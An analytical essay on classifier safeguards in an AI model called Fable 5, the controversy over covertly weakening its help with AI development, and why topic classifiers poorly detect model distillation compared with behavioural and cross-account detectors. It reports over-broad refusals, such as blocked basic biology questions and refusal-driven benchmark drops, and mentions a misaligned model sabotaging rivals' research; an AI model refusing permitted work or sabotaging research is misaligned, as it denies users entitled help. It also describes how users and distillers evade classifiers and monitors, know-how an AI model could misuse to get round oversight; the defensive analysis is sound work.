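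They later added a cheaper classifier in front of the main one and set its threshold the opposite way, low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. A false alarm at this stage does little harm, because the system only passes the request to the better classifier instead of refusing it. About 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Since the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, the pair cost roughly 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the cost of running the second on everything. The final version, which also used probes, flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system.

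Fable 5's safeguards trigger far more often. In its launch post, Anthropic said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but much of the difference comes from scope. Cunningham and colleagues were trying to detect requests for help with weapons, whereas Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on nearly all biology.

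This makes some apparent mistakes hard to interpret. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a test the day after launch in which the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. The classifier may have misread the question, or it may have correctly applied a very broad rule. Anthropic also builds in a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary.

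Such blocks make a model less useful to people in the affected fields. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testers counted its refusals as failures.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests then triggered the safeguard about 85% less often. Part of that reduction comes from blocking a smaller area, so the 85% figure doesn't measure how much better the classifier became at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate.

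### The two measures in Fable 5

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June announced classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When one triggered, Anthropic's next-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would get a notice. Anthropic's much longer *System Card* (2026), which documents Fable 5's safety testing, describes a fourth restriction, on frontier AI development.

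| Area | What triggers the safeguard | At launch | After the change of 11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Exploits, malware and other attack tools | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Biology and chemistry | Most requests on these subjects | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
| Distillation | Requests that appear to be part of a distillation attempt | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | The same |
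| Frontier AI development | Requests about, for example, pretraining pipelines or chip design | Hidden weakening of Fable 5's answer | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |

Anthropic's reason for the distillation classifier is the one it had given in February, that a copy may lack the original's safeguards.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for software developers, lists three codes that the API returns when it blocks a request: "cyber", "bio" and "reasoning_extraction". The last covers attempts to extract the model's summarised thinking. The word "distillation" does not appear in the guide, but the launch post also has three categories, and "cyber" and "bio" match two of them, so "reasoning_extraction" is almost certainly the code for the distillation classifier. If so, the classifier detects a particular kind of request, and the subject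 of the question that the model is reasoning about should not matter.

The AI-development safeguard does depend on subject. Anthropic gives three examples of what it covers:

- **Pretraining pipelines.** These are the programs that prepare enormous quantities of text and feed it to a new model.
- **Distributed training infrastructure.** This is the software that splits one training run across thousands of processors.
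- **Accelerator design.** Accelerators are the specialised chips on which developers train and run models.

Anthropic adds that the classifiers "narrowly target" this work and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but this gives little guidance on scope. A doctoral student training a small model on eight processors may ask for much the same code as a company using ten thousand, and the prompt may not mention how many processors are involved. A classifier would have to infer the scale from other details or flag both requests.

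### Why restrict help with building models

Anthropic says it is concerned about speeding up AI development in general. It is particularly worried about helping other developers build similarly dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", a concern it had already raised in a February risk report. It says it is uncertain how severe these risks are. It also argues that a technical restriction avoids helping the companies most willing to break its terms.

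The danger Anthropic describes depends on who is asking and how careful they are, but a topic classifier assesses only what they ask. It would treat a cautious laboratory and a reckless one alike if they sent the same question about distributed training. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic tries to solve this problem with trusted-access programmes, which give vetted customers fewer restrictions, but its launch post describes no such programme for AI development.

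Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep rivals from using its best model. A later section heading in the system card calls the original measure "competitive use safeguards". The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* cites a report in The Information that developers feared Anthropic would restrict even basic features for AI-powered apps to protect its own products. The heading doesn't prove that the safety argument was a pretext, and Anthropic could have both motives. But a company could adopt the same restriction for purely competitive reasons, so the restriction alone is weak evidence of concern about safety.

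### How press reports combined them

Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's help with building models. The original system card, which Interconnects quotes, contrasted this hidden measure with Anthropic's visible interventions for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, "and distillation attempts". WinBuzzer (2026) was therefore wrong to report on 11 June that Fable 5's design had let Anthropic degrade or alter "suspected distillation answers" without notice.

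Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* made a different mistake, reporting that Fable 5 had quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The original card stated that Fable 5 would answer these requests itself, without falling back to another model, and that Anthropic would limit how useful the answers were. Anthropic introduced rerouting later, as the remedy.

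Anthropic's announcement of the measures made such errors more likely. The forum post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that the launch post left out the AI-development safeguard. A reader who had heard about a hidden restriction on competitors would find only one measure in the launch post that fitted, the distillation classifier. The revised card doesn't clarify the difference, because it introduces all four safeguards as classifiers that detect "topics", although a distillation attempt is not a topic.

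### Hidden weakening and the reaction to it

The original card named three ways of weakening Fable 5's answers. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so Anthropic could switch in a version that was worse at this kind of work.

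The revised card's section on model welfare has more on how Anthropic developed these methods. Early prototypes made Fable 5's underlying model fail repeatedly at reasoning, in a way that resembled distress. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase the signs of distress it tracked.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The revised card no longer has these figures, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes them from the original.

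These figures don't show how much the safeguard affected the organisations concerned, because Anthropic did not publish their share of traffic. Suppose all of the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, the safeguard would have affected 30% of what they sent. If they were heavier users and sent 3% of all requests, it would have affected 1%. The effect on a typical AI company or university group could therefore have been anywhere from slight to severe.

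Researchers found the passage within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected their objections. Lambert called the loss of access "appalling" and thought the policy made Anthropic look opposed to science. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser now at the Foundation for American Innovation, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to develop an AI scientist, warned that the restriction would also hold back medical research that relies on AI.

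Critics also worried about how hidden weakening would affect academic testing, according to Understanding AI. A researcher measuring how well Fable 5 does at some part of AI development could not tell whether a low score meant that the model was poor at the task or that the safeguard was active. A visible fallback at least lets testers count the affected answers separately.

In its risk assessment for Fable 5, Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other well-resourced AI developers. As thezvi notes, Anthropic was guarding against this sabotage while making the same model less useful for some of that research. A restriction the company chose is different from sabotage a model undertakes by itself, but a customer who received a mysteriously bad answer could not tell which had caused it.

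### The change to a visible fallback

By late Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic had announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. On 11 June it revised the system card, and its developer account on X published a fuller explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

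When a safeguard is visible, users can see when the classifier has flagged a request and keep rephrasing it until the notice disappears. To catch these rephrasings, the classifier has to flag a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. A hidden safeguard is harder to probe, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner with "very few false positives". It had chosen the hidden version for that reason, but decided after the backlash that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them and why. Anthropic warned that the visible version would block more legitimate work while the company improved its classifiers, but did not estimate how much more.

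The first half of this argument is sound but limited. thezvi agrees that it was Anthropic's real reasoning, but he still thinks the decision was a serious mistake. He argues that a hidden measure affecting 0.03% of requests may make people suspicious of 3% of them, and he would accept ten times as many interventions if they were visible. His numbers are illustrative, since nobody measured how many users became suspicious.

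Secrecy would also have been least effective against the best-funded rivals. Anthropic had disclosed the measure in its system card, so competitors knew to look for it. A large company could test Fable 5's engineering advice by running the code and comparing the results with those from other models, which a graduate student could less easily afford to do. The argument about probing applies equally to distillation, where Anthropic used a visible safeguard from the start.

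Before the change, Lambert asked in his Interconnects post, "why isn't there a classifier to downgrade AI research requests?" Anthropic then adopted one. Lambert welcomed the change in a note added on 11 June, but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison thought Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely. Howard's objection also remains, since Anthropic's own researchers can still use the unrestricted model.

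An engineer blocked from using Fable 5 can still put questions to Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software problems, Fable 5 scored 80% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a more demanding programming benchmark, they scored 29.3% and 13.4%. These tests are not specifically about building language models, but they suggest that the safeguard leaves a competitor with moderately weaker help on routine engineering and much weaker help on difficult problems. Opus would still be strong enough to provide much of the engineering help that Anthropic accuses Alibaba of obtaining.

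### The policy since June

Under the revised card, when a request to Fable 5 is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, the latest Opus model answers it and the user sees which model answered. The main API blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason, but customers can choose to have Opus answer automatically. By August, the latest Opus model was Opus 5, and Anthropic was sending flagged biology requests to it.

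Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describe safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but none for frontier AI development. This is weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the restriction, because the launch post for Fable 5 also left it out when it was certainly in force.

OpenAI's contract bans customers from using responses on any subject to train competing models. Because the ban covers only how customers use responses, it doesn't establish whether OpenAI also screens requests for help with building models.

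## Why a topic classifier misses distillation

A classifier for AI research can help a provider find distillation only if distillers ask about AI research more often than other customers do. Most of them probably don't. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer copying a model needs the teacher's behaviour on the tasks that the student's own users will bring, and few of those tasks concern AI research.
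2. The developer's prompts can therefore resemble ordinary use.
3. A topic classifier responds only to the subject matter of an exchange.
4. If every subject is equally common in distillation and in ordinary use, a topic classifier flags the same share of both, whatever its threshold.

If all four hold, learning that a request is about AI research leaves the provider exactly as suspicious of it as before.

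The claim about what a copier needs rests on the coverage inequality. On what users ask about, Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up less than 8% of ChatGPT use. That category presumably includes most questions about AI research, as well as spreadsheet work and homework.

A topic classifier is meant to respond only to subject matter, but because it learns from labelled examples, it may also pick up on wording or length. It might therefore flag some distillation requests if they happened to be phrased oddly, but only by chance, because it wasn't trained to detect distillation.

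The last premise is a short piece of probability. Suppose the classifier gives each request a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold t. The share of distillation requests that it flags is

P(score > t | distillation) = Σₖ P(score > t | subject k) × P(subject k | distillation)

where k runs over the possible subjects. The formula for ordinary requests is the same, with "ordinary" in place of "distillation". If the score depends only on the subject, the first factor is the same in both formulas. If subjects are equally common, so is the second. The two sums are then equal at every threshold, and their ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is 1. A flag changes the odds that a request is distillation according to Bayes' rule:

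odds after a flag = likelihood ratio × odds before

Multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

### A million requests

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are distillation, and 2% of both the distillation requests and the other requests concern AI research. These figures are invented. Suppose also that the provider has a perfect topic classifier, which flags every request about AI research and no others.

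| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary use | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier misses 9,800 of the 10,000 distillation requests, and 99% of the requests it flags come from other people. Flagging 20,000 requests at random would work equally well on average.

This classifier already makes no mistakes about subject matter, so a sharper one would not do better. A worse classifier might recognise only 90% of AI-research requests and wrongly flag 1% of everything else. It would flag 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01, or 2.78%, of both kinds of traffic, which is 278 distillation requests and 27,522 ordinary ones. The perfect classifier flags over 7,700 fewer ordinary requests, which is a real benefit to customers. But it also catches 78 fewer distillation requests, because the worse classifier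 flags some of them by mistaking their topic for AI research. With either classifier, 1% of the flagged requests are distillation.

### Campaigns that concentrate on a few subjects

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that every subject is equally common from the fact that prompts can resemble ordinary use. A single prompt can look normal even when the campaign as a whole looks unusual.

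A single distillation prompt can look like an ordinary request. Jiang writes that, to an API, "a distillation query is indistinguishable from a legitimate one". This fits the maths, programming and writing prompts in Jiang's own experiment, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a request to write out hidden reasoning may well reveal its purpose. Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen used repeatedly and at scale, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anthropic said the prompt "may seem benign on its own". Its topic is data analysis, so a classifier for AI research would probably not flag it.

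Anthropic describes whole campaigns very differently. In its February announcement, it listed "massive volume concentrated in a few areas" among the hallmarks of a distillation attack and said that the focus of the prompts differed from normal use. If so, some subjects were more common in those campaigns than in normal traffic, and a topic classifier aimed at those subjects would do better than chance.

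Coding is the obvious topic to try, because MiniMax's campaign, which produced most of the exchanges in that announcement, was reportedly aimed at agentic coding and tool use. This estimate therefore assumes that 80% of distillation requests are about coding. For ordinary use, Semafor reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 36% of Claude's usage. That figure dates from September 2025 and covers slightly more than coding, but it is adequate for an estimate.

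On the same million requests, a perfect coding classifier flags 8,000 distillation requests and 356,400 ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/36, or about 2.2, and about 2% of the flagged requests are distillation. The table compares this with other assumptions.

| Subject and its share of each kind of traffic | Distillation flagged | Ordinary use flagged | Likelihood ratio | Flags that are right |
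|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research: 2% of distillation, 2% of ordinary use | 200 | 19,800 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Coding: 80% and 36% | 8,000 | 356,400 | 2.2 | 2.2% |
| Coding: 100% and 36% | 10,000 | 356,400 | 2.8 | 2.7% |
| Coding: 80% and 8%, as on ChatGPT | 8,000 | 79,200 | 10 | 9.2% |

The coding classifier catches most of the distillation, but a provider that acted on its flags would block over a third of its customers' requests. Even if every distillation request were about coding, fewer than 3% of the flags would be right. The classifier does better for a provider like OpenAI, whose customers ask for less code, though over 90% of the flags would still be wrong. If distillation made up 10% of Claude's traffic instead of 1%, about 20% of the coding flags would be right.

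A topic classifier could work well for a narrower subject. Suppose distillation is 1% of traffic, and half of the distillation requests are competition geometry problems, compared with one in a thousand ordinary requests. In a million requests, a geometry classifier would flag 5,000 distillation requests and 990 ordinary ones, so 83% of its flags would be right. Even if every distillation request were on the chosen subject, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 divided by the subject's share of ordinary requests. The ratio has to exceed 99 for most flags to be right, so the subject can make up at most about 1% of ordinary requests.

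Real distillers are unlikely to be this easy to catch by topic. The provider would have to know the subject beforehand, and a distiller who had finished with geometry would move on to something else. Distillers' subjects also tend to be common ones, because distillers want what the model does best, and ordinary customers pay for the same things. Anthropic says that the February campaigns targeted Claude's strongest capabilities: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding.

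What about counting subjects over a whole account, instead of judging one request at a time? On paper this looks powerful. With coding at 80% and 36%, each request from a distiller raises the logarithm of the odds by an average of

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.36) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.64) ≈ 0.41

The odds start at 1 to 99, whose logarithm is −4.6, so about twelve requests should bring them to even if every ordinary customer asks about code 36% of the time. But many customers are programmers who ask about little else. In the extreme case, 36% of ordinary accounts ask only about code and the rest never do. The provider then learns no more from a thousand coding requests by one account than it did from the first, that the customer may be a programmer.

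The equal-subjects assumption is most realistic for the campaigns that allegedly forwarded live customers' requests to Claude. Even there, Kimi's customers may ask about different things than Claude's do. But that difference would come from the two groups' interests, and there is no obvious reason for those to differ most on AI research.

### Requests that do resemble AI research

A copier may also want things from the teacher that the student's users would never ask for. For example, DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do grading, and Zhipu allegedly had it tidy up captured reasoning traces. A reader who knew that these tasks were steps in building a language model would call them AI development.

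But a classifier has to recognise these requests from their text, which may contain little evidence of their purpose. A grading request contains a question, an answer and criteria. If the answer is a legal memo, the request is about law as much as about AI. Teachers also grade essays with rubrics, and many companies use one model to check their customer-service chatbot's replies. A request to tidy up a chemistry reasoning trace looks like ordinary chemistry editing. None of the three examples in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes this kind of work, so the AI-development safeguard may not cover it.

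How much a broader classifier might catch depends on the share of traffic made up of such requests, which published figures indicate only roughly. In February, Anthropic mentioned grading only for DeepSeek, whose exchanges were less than 1% of the total and also served other purposes. Zhipu's exchanges, most of them apparently for cleaning up traces, were about 2% of the September total. The other developers may have done similar work that Anthropic did not describe.

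Suppose, generously, that 10% of distillation requests are for grading and similar work, and that the classifier labels half of them as AI research. It then flags 500 of those 1,000 requests and 2% of the other 9,000, for a total of 680, and misses 9,320. The likelihood ratio rises to 3.4, and 3.3% of flags are correct. But a classifier that flags grading will also flag legitimate grading. If 1% of ordinary requests are of this type and the classifier flags half of them, it flags another 4,950 legitimate requests, and the share of correct flags falls to 2.7%.

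Requests for help with fine-tuning are easier to recognise. When SenseTime allegedly asked Claude to write its distillation pipeline, the subject was AI development. Such a request is not itself distillation, but flagging it might lead an investigator to an account whose other ten thousand requests look harmless. This is probably the best use of a topic classifier against distillation. It works only if the distiller sends both kinds of request through accounts that the provider can connect, and the investigator would still have to distinguish that account from those of students and companies who fine-tune models legitimately.

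The premise fails completely for a distiller who wants a student that is good only at AI research. All 10,000 distillation requests would then be about AI research, and a perfect topic classifier would catch every one, giving a likelihood ratio of 50. Even then, it would also flag the 19,800 ordinary requests about AI research, so only about a third of its flags would be right. This kind of distillation could become more common if developers come to rely on their own models for research, but none of the campaigns Anthropic has described fits it.

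### What the safeguard was for

Anthropic did not mean its AI-development safeguard to stop distillation. Its system card treats AI development and distillation as separate targets, so the safeguard is not defective because it misses distillation.

The argument therefore counts only against the claim that restricting AI-research topics defends against distillation. Some early news reports came close to making that claim when they treated Fable 5's two measures as one. Understanding AI was more careful, and inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China, using Claude to build competing models. This is a fair reading, but the restriction affects only rivals who ask Claude for engineering advice, not those who train on its answers.

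The system card could add to this confusion because it presents the classifiers partly as a way to enforce Anthropic's rule against using Claude to develop competing models. Training a competing model on Claude's answers about cooking also breaks that rule, but a classifier for AI development can enforce it only when the request itself is about AI development.

The safeguard might still slow distillation indirectly by making engineering help worse, since a distiller needs training infrastructure as well as data. But a distiller blocked from using Fable 5 can still get much of that help from Opus.

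### Who is flagged instead

In the example, the 19,800 ordinary requests that the classifier flags come from people who work on AI but are not distilling anything. They would include students, academics, safety researchers, and engineers at companies that train their own models.

Anthropic's real safeguard is much narrower than the one in the example. Anthropic first expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 300 requests in a million. If distillation is 1% of traffic, it accounts for 10,000 of those million requests. The safeguard would flag only three of them if the restricted subjects were equally common in distillation and other traffic. Even if all 300 flagged requests were distillation, the safeguard would catch only 3% of it. If distillation were only 0.03% of traffic, the safeguard could in principle catch all of it, but only if distillers asked about nothing except the restricted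 subjects. The 0.03% estimate also predates the visible version of the safeguard, which Anthropic expected to flag more.

A flag harms a distiller less than a researcher. A distiller who sees that a weaker model has answered can leave that exchange out of the training set and use one of the other 98% instead. The distilled model may end up slightly worse at AI research. A doctoral student writing a thesis on distributed training has no such substitute, because they need an answer to the flagged question. Narrowing the classifier would help the doctoral student but make no difference to the distiller.

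### What researchers have measured

The argument so far rests on the definition of a topic classifier and on assumptions about what distillers ask. Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would run an AI-research classifier on known distillation traffic and on ordinary traffic and compare how often it triggers. Anthropic could run this test with the exchanges it attributes to Alibaba and the others.

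*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, by the independent researcher Khilar (2026), provides the closest published measurement. Khilar took real conversations from WildChat and replaced some of the users with 50 simulated accounts that worked for one distiller and together sent about 1,640 prompts a week. Each week, a program picked out the group of accounts that seemed most coordinated, and Khilar tried two simple measures of subject matter on that group. The first was topic concentration, and the second was a classifier trained to tell questions from datasets apart from ordinary chat.

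Both measures had an AUC between 0.69 and 0.84. AUC is the probability that a week with a campaign scores higher than a week without one, and 0.5 is chance. But when Khilar set the threshold to allow false alarms in 1% of weeks, the measures caught no campaigns, because "the most dataset-like accounts in every week are benign". Those accounts determined the threshold, and the distiller's accounts scored below it. In one respect, the test was easier than real detection, because the distiller controlled between 14% and 50% of the accounts examined, a far larger share than any real campaign is likely to have.

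A more complex statistic, which also tested for unusual concentrations of subjects across accounts, did much better against some campaigns. The table shows how often it caught each campaign over 24 weeks.

| Prompts in the campaign | Weeks in which the statistic caught it |
|---|---|
| Model-written maths problems | 93% |
| Model-written programming tasks | 62% |
| Broad instructions, from the Alpaca dataset | 1% |
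| Real users' prompts, chosen at random | 1% |

We would expect this pattern from the likelihood ratio. The maths campaign stood out because few WildChat users ask about maths, while the broad campaign rarely stood out. As Khilar points out, the statistic detects a shift in topics, and distillation is only one possible cause. When an innocent customer used three or ten accounts to test a model on school maths questions, the statistic triggered in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it did for distillation. Testing on a broad set of exam questions triggered it in only 2% to 7% of weeks.

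Khilar also proves a limit on any monitor that sees only prompts. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, some innocent group of users sends prompts with the same statistical pattern as the campaign's. A monitor that raises false alarms in at most a share α of weeks can then catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. For example, if such a group appears every other week and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign at most 2% of the time. The limit holds because the monitor has to treat identical prompts identically.

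But a distiller whose prompts resemble ordinary use will teach its student more slowly if the student needs a skill ordinary users seldom ask about. Khilar trained a small student on 3,000 exchanges from each campaign and tested it on school maths. The easily detected maths campaign raised its score by 10.4 points. Of the campaigns that escaped every detector, the best raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much. The gap should be smaller for a general assistant, which needs ordinary prompts anyway, although Khilar did not test one. The experiment used a single very small student and a single benchmark, with answers from existing datasets instead of a live teacher, so the 42% is only a rough indication.

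The wording and subjects of many prompts together can reveal more than any single prompt. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared batches of 1,500 prompts with past legitimate traffic, without singling out any subject in advance. Their attack prompts came from medicine, reading-comprehension exercises and text derived from Wikipedia, and they note that such prompts often look harmless individually. Their method flagged every batch made up entirely of attack prompts and only 0.3% of legitimate batches. When attack prompts made up 5% of a batch, it flagged 59%. They did not test the 1% assumed in the example above. In some tests, their legitimate traffic was also unusually uniform, such as a collection of film reviews, which makes attack prompts easier to detect than in general-purpose API traffic.

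None of these experiments included a campaign about AI research or a classifier for it. They show that prompt content can expose a campaign when its mix of subjects is unusual for that provider, but reveals little when the mix is broad. Even when the mix is unusual, the content may expose only part of the campaign. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, notes that a content-based alarm identifies only the accounts whose questions trigger it. In the earlier experiments, these were 12% to 31% of the distiller's accounts.

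Anthropic's newer safeguards look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, whatever the subject. On 12 October the company claimed that these safeguards had cut by 90% to 99% the number of reasoning tokens that distillers obtained, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed these figures, and the reduction is due to several other measures as well as the classifier. But we can use the false positive rate alone to estimate what a provider could gain by ignoring the subject of requests. In the example of a million requests, a classifier with that rate would flag at most 990 ordinary ones. If it caught only a tenth of the distillation, its likelihood ratio would be at least 100, and at least half of its flags would be right.

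## Detecting extraction by behaviour and across accounts

A provider can look for signs of extraction without considering a request's subject, by checking what the user asks the model to do and how closely the request matches thousands of others. The most revealing sign is an attempt to obtain protected reasoning, the trace that a provider hides or shows only in summary. Patterns across requests and accounts that suggest extraction include repeated templates, shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and far heavier use than a subscription normally gets.

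An extraction classifier is meant to detect the act of extraction, whatever the topic. A student who asks Claude how to multiply 17 by 24 wants an explanation written for a reader, which Claude gives in its normal answer, while a distiller wants the reasoning Claude wrote before answering. Both may ask for the solution "step by step", so the classifier has to infer which one the customer is trying to obtain.

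When the classifier judges this well, one flagged request can be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 100 or more. But the provider has to combine many requests to detect a pattern, because each one may add almost no evidence.

### Adding up weak evidence

Because each likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, the logarithms add up:

ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + Σᵢ ln LRᵢ

where LRᵢ is the likelihood ratio of signal i. The unit of these natural logarithms is the nat. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72, and 0.01 nats multiplies them by only 1.01. No provider would act on 0.01 nats. But 1,000 requests that each carry that much evidence add up to 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000.

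The result depends heavily on how many requests the provider can connect. In the forwarded traffic that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, each account carried about 56 requests over ten days. If each request provides 0.01 nats of evidence, 56 requests multiply the odds of extraction by only 1.75. The table assumes the provider starts with a 1% probability of extraction.

| Requests linked | Total evidence in nats | Odds multiplied by | Probability of distillation |
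|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% |
| 56 | 0.56 | 1.75 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A distiller who sends 1,000 requests through one account gives the provider 10 nats of evidence, enough to be nearly certain of the extraction. If the distiller splits the requests among 18 accounts, the total evidence is the same, but each account looks only slightly more suspicious than average. The provider can recover the full 10 nats only if it can tell that the accounts belong together.

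If distillers ask about AI research as often as everyone else, a flag from a topic classifier for AI research has a likelihood ratio of 1. Each flag adds ln 1, which is zero, to the total log-likelihood ratio, so even a million flags don't help identify distillers.

The sum also assumes that the signals are independent among distillation requests, and separately among ordinary ones, so that the signal from one request doesn't help predict the signal from another. This assumption often fails for real customers because they have habits. Some programmers, for example, ask about little except code.

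Even a small correlation makes a large difference. Suppose the provider gives each request a suspicion score, and the scores for distillation and for ordinary use follow bell curves of equal width. If one distillation request gives 0.01 nats on average, and any two scores from the same source have correlation r, then n requests give an average of

0.01n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand requests give 10 nats if r = 0, but only 0.91 nats if r = 0.01, which multiplies the odds by about 2.5. At r = 0.01, more requests cannot bring the total above 1 nat. The factor of 22,000 is therefore a best case. A provider can get closer to it by combining signals whose errors are unlikely to share a cause, such as payment details and the wording of prompts.

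### Linking the accounts

In February, Anthropic said it had connected the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek by their identical patterns of requests, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software divides work among accounts to get more done, keep going if one fails, and avoid detection. Moonshot's hundreds of accounts were of several types and used different routes to Claude, so they were harder to recognise as one operation.

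The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers also watch how much customers use their accounts. Providers set a fixed subscription price on the assumption that most people will use only part of their allowance, so a subscription shared by a whole team may stand out for its high use relative to its price. The agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for traffic on the scale of a large company.

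Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A programmer may leave a coding agent running all night. An employer may pay for 200 accounts with one card, and scheduled jobs at unrelated companies often start on the hour. Such coincidences are more troublesome because there are so many pairs of accounts to compare. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly links only one pair in a billion still produces 500 false links.

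Correctly linking accounts can still weaken the evidence, because Anthropic found that proxy networks mix distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In the bell-curve example, an ordinary request lowers the total by 0.01 nats on average. If half the requests in a linked group are ordinary, the expected total is zero, even if the group contains hundreds of distillation requests.

Providers can also make it harder to open so many accounts. Anthropic said in February that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which were the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. If each account costs more to obtain, the distiller has to either pay more or use fewer accounts and send more requests through each one. Sending more requests through each account gives the provider more evidence per account.

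### Testing a window of traffic

A provider can also test a mixed stream of requests without first working out which customer sent each one. The detector by Liu, Guo and Dong tests batches of 1,500 prompts, called traffic windows, which may come from one account, a group of accounts or everyone using the API at the time.

Their method had two forerunners, both designed to protect image classifiers. PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019) checks whether the distances between a user's queries follow a bell curve, as they tend to in normal use. SEAT (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) looks for accounts that send many similar pairs of images.

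Liu and his co-authors first use a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A function k then gives each pair of embeddings a similarity between 0 and 1. The detector compares a window X with a batch of legitimate prompts Y by calculating the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

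If the average similarity is 0.5 within each set and between them, the result is zero. If a distiller's templates raise the average within X to 0.6 and the other two averages stay at 0.5, the result is 0.1. The detector averages the result over 20 legitimate batches to reduce the effect of any unusual batch.

To set the threshold, the researchers compared pairs of legitimate batches with each other 1,000 times and chose the value that 95% of the results fell below. This required no examples of attacks. The detector's false alarm rate is 0.3%, far below the 5% that the threshold might suggest, probably because each new window's score is an average over 20 comparisons, which varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold.

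They tested fourteen combinations of attack and legitimate prompts, and adapted the older methods to the same text embeddings. The table also includes Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure of how far a prompt lies from the centre of normal traffic.

| Method | Legitimate windows flagged | Caught at 5% attack prompts | Caught at 10% | Caught at 25% | Caught at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
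| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more windows at 5%, but it also raised far more false alarms. A provider with ten million requests a day would have about 6,700 windows to check. If all were legitimate, MMD would flag about 20 and Mahalanobis distance nearly 950. PRADA and SEAT did much worse in their original form than after adaptation. The original PRADA flagged 51.6% of legitimate users and 49.0% of attackers, so it did no better than chance.

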